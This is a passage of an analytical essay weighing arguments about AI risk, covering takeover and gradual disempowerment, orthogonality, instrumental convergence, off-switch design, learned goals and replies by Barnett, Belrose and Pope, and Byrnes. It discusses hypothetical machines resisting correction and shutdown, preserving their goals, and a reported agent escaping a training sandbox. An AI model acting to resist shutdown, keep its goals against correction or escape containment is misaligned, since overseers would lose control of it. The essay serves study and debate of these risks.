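For Claim 3, the biggest gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that they exclude military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, although a decisive strategic advantage is largely a military matter. They also argue that no AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, but concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. If that becomes true of more kinds of work, people may keep formal authority while machines make the decisions.

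### Would people notice?

A critic who went through the essay claim by claim in 2024 finds the stamp story too vague to believe, partly because Soares doesn't explain how anyone would keep the nanomachines running. The critic also argues that an agent producing so many stamps and absorbing so many resources would attract attention, and somebody would try to control it or take the resources away. The critic adds that complex plans are less likely to work than simple ones, which people who predict AI catastrophe tend to forget.

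That is a fair objection to any particular story. A plan with five steps, each 80 percent likely to work if the earlier ones did, succeeds only about a third of the time. But Soares offers the stamps as an extreme example, and his claim holds if any one of many possible routes works. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare several plans at once. If six independent plans each had a 10 percent chance, at least one would succeed 47 percent of the time, above the original threshold of 43 percent. The plans would hardly be independent, though, because people who uncovered one would start looking for the others.

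MIRI also answers that people may notice a threat and still fail to stop it. A cautious project may halt while a careless one carries on, and shutting AI down becomes more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it. A recent case gives some support to both sides. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. People noticed and intervened, as the critic would expect, but they did so after the escape, and the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

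### Losing influence without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, labor income is about 60 percent of GDP, and consumers, who mostly live on that income, account for about 70 percent of spending.

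AI could remove the need for human work. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gained from replacing them would spend money to influence laws and public opinion. Even brutal governments of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but a government that ran on AI might survive that failure.

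In the milder version of this outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain rich through investments or a basic income while their share in economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities, which is already true of the repairer on 20 cents an hour.

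In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI could become dominant without anyone having a decisive advantage, because ordinary buying and selling is enough. Many competing AI services would offer little protection, since competition pushes people out. This could happen even if every system did what its designers intended. The argument therefore survives most of the objections to Soares's.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this scenario barely fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, organize and resist, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrived. People can act on expectation alone, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail bring it down by withdrawing their money. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power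 as a precedent, since fear of accidents led to a backlash in many countries that severely held back the industry.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why coordination would be hard, but to predict a permanent loss of influence they would have to show that coordination would fail. Resistance would probably be most effective early on, while employers still needed workers and a strike could hurt them. But people would also have lost the least at that stage and might see little reason to resist.

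### The "if" in Claim 3

Claim 3 is about what will happen *if* people create highly intelligent AI. In 2015 Soares was almost sure that they would create superintelligence within a century or two, barring catastrophe. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, treated the matter as more of a choice. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This reason is close to the dominance reading of Claim 3 and doesn't depend on Claim 4.

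Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

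Perplexity measures capability but not what Narayanan and Kapoor call power, which includes how much a system controls. A capability ceiling that every lab respected would still make it harder for one lab to get far ahead, so it could help prevent a decisive advantage. It would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which requires only that AI do ordinary work more cheaply than people.

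## Claim 4: whether such AI would be beneficial by default

Under Claim 4, Soares imagines a critic who expects smarter machines to be kinder, just as people have become kinder. The critic also expects them to be better at working out what we value, and therefore better at acting on it. Soares agrees that a sufficiently intelligent system could figure out our intentions, but he denies that it would therefore carry them out. A con artist, for example, understands very well what her victims hope for, and this makes her better at robbing them.

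Soares writes that no "spark of compassion" appears in a computer once it becomes capable enough. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why human history is a poor guide here. A member of an intelligent social species may well have evolved group loyalty, resentment of freeloaders or concern for its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

### Why a machine would keep a bad goal

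Soares gives the example of a machine programmed to cure cancer. One part of it predicts how the world would look after each possible action. Another part ranks the predictions, and the machine does whatever leads to a high-ranked outcome. The shortest path it finds to a world without cancer may involve kidnapping people for experiments. It may also resist its programmers' attempts to change it, because those attempts would slow it down.

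Soares argues that intelligence alone would not lead such a machine to replace a bad goal, even if it could rewrite its own code. It would still have to choose between possible rewrites, and it would rank them the way it ranks everything else. It would adopt a gentler goal only if it predicted that doing so would lead to a cure.

Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and lists some exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A more powerful machine captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with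 every paperclip the captor finds. The machine accepts the new goal because doing so serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

People are less consistent about keeping their goals. Bostrom mentions that someone may decide to have a child without yet valuing it, expecting to love it later. He suspects that we let our goals drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for a machine with one explicit goal that governs everything it does, and weaker for one whose motives are as muddled as ours.

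### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The example rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The words "more or less" allow for a few odd cases, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

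Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He names survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot with no fear of death still takes the safer of two roads on its way to fetch milk, because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed. Bostrom adds that an agent may gain little from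 expanding if it has no easy way to acquire resources or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. How dangerous these subgoals are therefore depends partly on Claim 3.

The orthogonality thesis refutes critics who think a hostile superintelligence is impossible, but it gives no reason to think one is likely. Bostrom notes this limit himself. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the danger by treating a possible outcome as a likely one. Bostrom's separate reason for worry is that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was a sensible guess when programmers expected to write goals by hand, but it is much less obvious for a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

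### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first, a superintelligence exceeds people in virtually every domain, which should include thinking about ethics and which goals are worth having. In the second, which the orthogonality thesis uses, intelligence is only the ability to reach a given goal. They accept the superintelligence premise in the first sense and the orthogonality thesis in the second, but deny that the two together form a valid argument.

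They also doubt that either meaning of intelligence works throughout the argument. If intelligence includes reflection on goals, orthogonality looks doubtful, because people do revise their goals after thinking about them. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal. If intelligence is only skill at reaching a goal, they don't see how it becomes dangerous, since a chess program can be superhuman at chess without any information about the world beyond the board.

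Häggström replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. Müller and Cannon imagine a machine that plays Go and ask why it would realize that killing everyone would help it win, but never that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad and conclude that it isn't. If "bad" means "fewer wins" to this machine, the claim is false, and a smarter mind is less likely to believe false claims. He concedes that his reply is less secure if some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Bostrom answers that, even then, a machine might plan superbly without whatever faculty it takes to fully grasp moral facts.

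Soares's essay avoids the charge because it consistently uses "intelligence" to mean problem-solving across many domains, which excludes a chess program. A machine that could outplan people in business and politics would have to understand their ethical arguments, much as the con artist understands trust. Müller and Cannon's objection works against Claim 4 only if understanding ethical arguments also motivates whoever understands them to act on them.

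### The broom and the cauldron

In his 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published, Soares explains how an innocent goal goes wrong. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines Mickey doing this with a program. Its objective function, or rule for scoring outcomes, gives 1 point for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Mickey's own scoring would also include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and many other items he never wrote down.

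The broom looks for actions with a high expected score. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. Pouring in more water, in case there is a leak, would raise this to 99.99 percent but would bring a 50 percent risk of a flood.

| Plan | Broom's expected score | Mickey's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep pouring | 0.9999 | 0.9999 − (0.5 × 10) = −4.0001 |

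The broom keeps pouring for a gain of 0.0009, while Mickey loses about 5 points. He would want it to continue only if the risk of a flood were below about 1 in 11,000, but the broom would continue even if a flood were certain. Although its score can't go above 1, it never stops because it can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable. Bostrom similarly points out that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has spare resources can go on counting the paperclips forever.

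Mickey could add a penalty for floods, but the broom's objective would still leave out other outcomes, some of which matter even when they are very unlikely. If a full cauldron is worth one point and a death subtracts a million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone cancels the whole value of filling the cauldron.

Giving the broom an off switch is also hard. If being switched off means a lower score, the broom has a reason to prevent it. Soares tries adding a second rule that takes over when someone presses a button and gives 1 point for being suspended. Now the broom has a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button, depending on which point is easier to get. He then adjusts the second score so that the broom expects the same score either way. If it expects 0.999 from filling the cauldron and 1 from suspension, he subtracts 0.001 from the suspension score. This removes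 any reason to press the button or block it, but also any reason to keep it working, so the broom would be willing to approve an update that deleted the button's code. As of 2017, Soares and his colleagues had found no rule that avoided all these faults, so the off switch was one of the technical problems he had in mind under Claim 4.

### From written goals to learned ones

Soares wrote in 2015 that "computers do exactly what you programmed them to do". This fits the broom, which followed the wrong rule that Mickey wrote. Today's AI developers instead write a training procedure, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes down the finished model's goals, if it has any. The computer still carries out every instruction exactly, but knowing this helps us very little in predicting what the model will do.

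Soares had already discussed this problem in 2017. He said that natural selection optimized human brains only to spread their genes. People ended up valuing love, justice, good food and much else that had helped their ancestors reproduce. Once birth control was available, they used it, even though they could understand what evolution had "selected" them for. Soares expected the same of an AI system that developers train without understanding its inner workings. The system's goal would match the developers' goal during training but diverge from it once the system had more options.

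By 2025, when MIRI was describing AI systems as "grown" rather than designed, this had become the main argument. In *The Problem*, MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) from getting that goal into the AI (inner alignment), and considers the second more fundamental.

*The Problem* adds that developers aren't on track for a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because they can't yet make an AI want anything in particular. But the cancer machine, the essay's main example for Claim 4, pursues the goal its programmers gave it, so it illustrates a failure that MIRI no longer expects. The newer argument fits today's AI better, but it is harder to check. A reader can work out from the broom's scoring rule why it floods the workshop, but nobody knows in advance which wrong goal a model will learn, so MIRI has to rely more on the analogy with evolution.

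### Knowing and caring

Language models have much of the common sense that the broom lacked. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it used to. He says developers need both a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and an AI that acts on those ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, and people could read its answers. Barnett thinks later models could supply the ratings, so nobody would have to write out Mickey's long list. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human welfare, or that MIRI expected AI to be ignorant of our values.

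MIRI's researchers reply that they always expected smart machines to understand us and thought the hard part was making them care. The 2015 essay supports the first point. But Barnett notes that in the 2017 talk Soares described getting the specified objectives right as "the serious question" and treated it as separate from making a system pursue them. Barnett also quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who admits that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. Barnett is right that getting the objectives right turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, at least if average human judgment is good enough.

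A judge that is usually right may not be good enough when a powerful system is searching for plans that the judge will approve. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If someone submits ten harmful plans, the judge will almost certainly reject them all, but a search through a billion would find about a thousand that pass. Even weak searches can turn up strange solutions. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up a signal from the test device and played it back.

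Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further than Barnett in *AI is easy to control*, where they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. They point out that parents can shape a child only from the outside, while developers can observe and modify everything in a neural network. They argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill its users, training would tend to repurpose the circuitry behind the plan to improve performance. Pope adds that human values are easy for a network to learn and to use in its decisions, so a model should become aligned before it becomes capable enough to destroy civilization.

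Soares responded in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), after only skimming the essay. He compares the two to someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce and, seeing that they do it well, doubts they would ever invent birth control. Squirrels aren't smart enough to invent it, so we can learn almost nothing from their good record about what smarter squirrels would do.

This reasoning is sound up to a point, though it seems to prevent any good result from counting against his theory. Suppose a weak model has a 90 percent chance of behaving well in some test if Soares is right, and a 99 percent chance if Belrose and Pope are right. Good behavior then favors Belrose and Pope by only 1.1 to 1, while bad behavior favors Soares by 10 to 1. But if fifty tests were independent, fifty good results would favor Belrose and Pope by more than 100 to 1. Soares has to say that the results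 aren't independent, because the same weakness explains all of them. That is harder to defend as models become more capable.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay, and that one can't infer anything about machine learning from what happened in evolution, because the causes are too different. He had already rejected a similar argument, that AI capabilities will suddenly take off as human ones did, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023). Training can adjust each connection according to its effect on the error, while natural selection works only through which organisms reproduce. MIRI concedes that training is much less random, but thinks that both processes find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them. Evolution does show that optimizing for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But it is a single case, and we can't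 infer from it how often this will happen in a quite different process.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that learning doesn't always erase hidden motives, since a person can have a secret desire for years while their brain keeps learning. He finds many of Belrose and Pope's claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models. But he expects the most powerful AI to learn more like brains do, and he doesn't think their arguments apply to it.

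### How much work "by default" leaves out

Present AI systems are useful, which seems to contradict Claim 4. MIRI replies that developers needed a long process of experiment and feedback to make them useful. Their usefulness shows that this process works for systems of today's ability. Whether that counts against Claim 4 depends on how much of this work the phrase "by default" excludes.

"By default" could mean "with no alignment work at all". This reading is closest to the essay, where Soares says that developers must solve problems "over and above" those of making AI more powerful and general. Even Belrose and Pope could accept the claim in this sense, since their confidence rests on methods that somebody has to apply. However, alignment work is hard to separate from work that makes AI more useful, because training on human feedback does both.

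"By default" could also mean "with ordinary commercial effort". Companies have good reasons to fix a harmful product, and if those reasons were enough, donors in 2015 didn't need to pay for extra research. Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in business incentives is a reason to reject this version of the claim. Byrnes gives reasons to accept it. He thinks an easy solution might go unused, because somebody who badly wants to win a war or get rich may build an AI that pursues that result single-mindedly, and others will be sure that AI can't be dangerous or will trust a safeguard that doesn't work. The sandbox escape at OpenAI that Constantin reported shows that ordinary effort can fail, but OpenAI paused training afterward, which shows that a company may accept a setback to fix a problem.

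Finally, "by default" could mean "even with the best effort anyone can make". In *The Problem*, MIRI comes close to this when it predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. Its call for a halt depends on this meaning. But in its 2015 fundraiser, MIRI assumed that the best effort could succeed, since there is no point in paying for research that can't.
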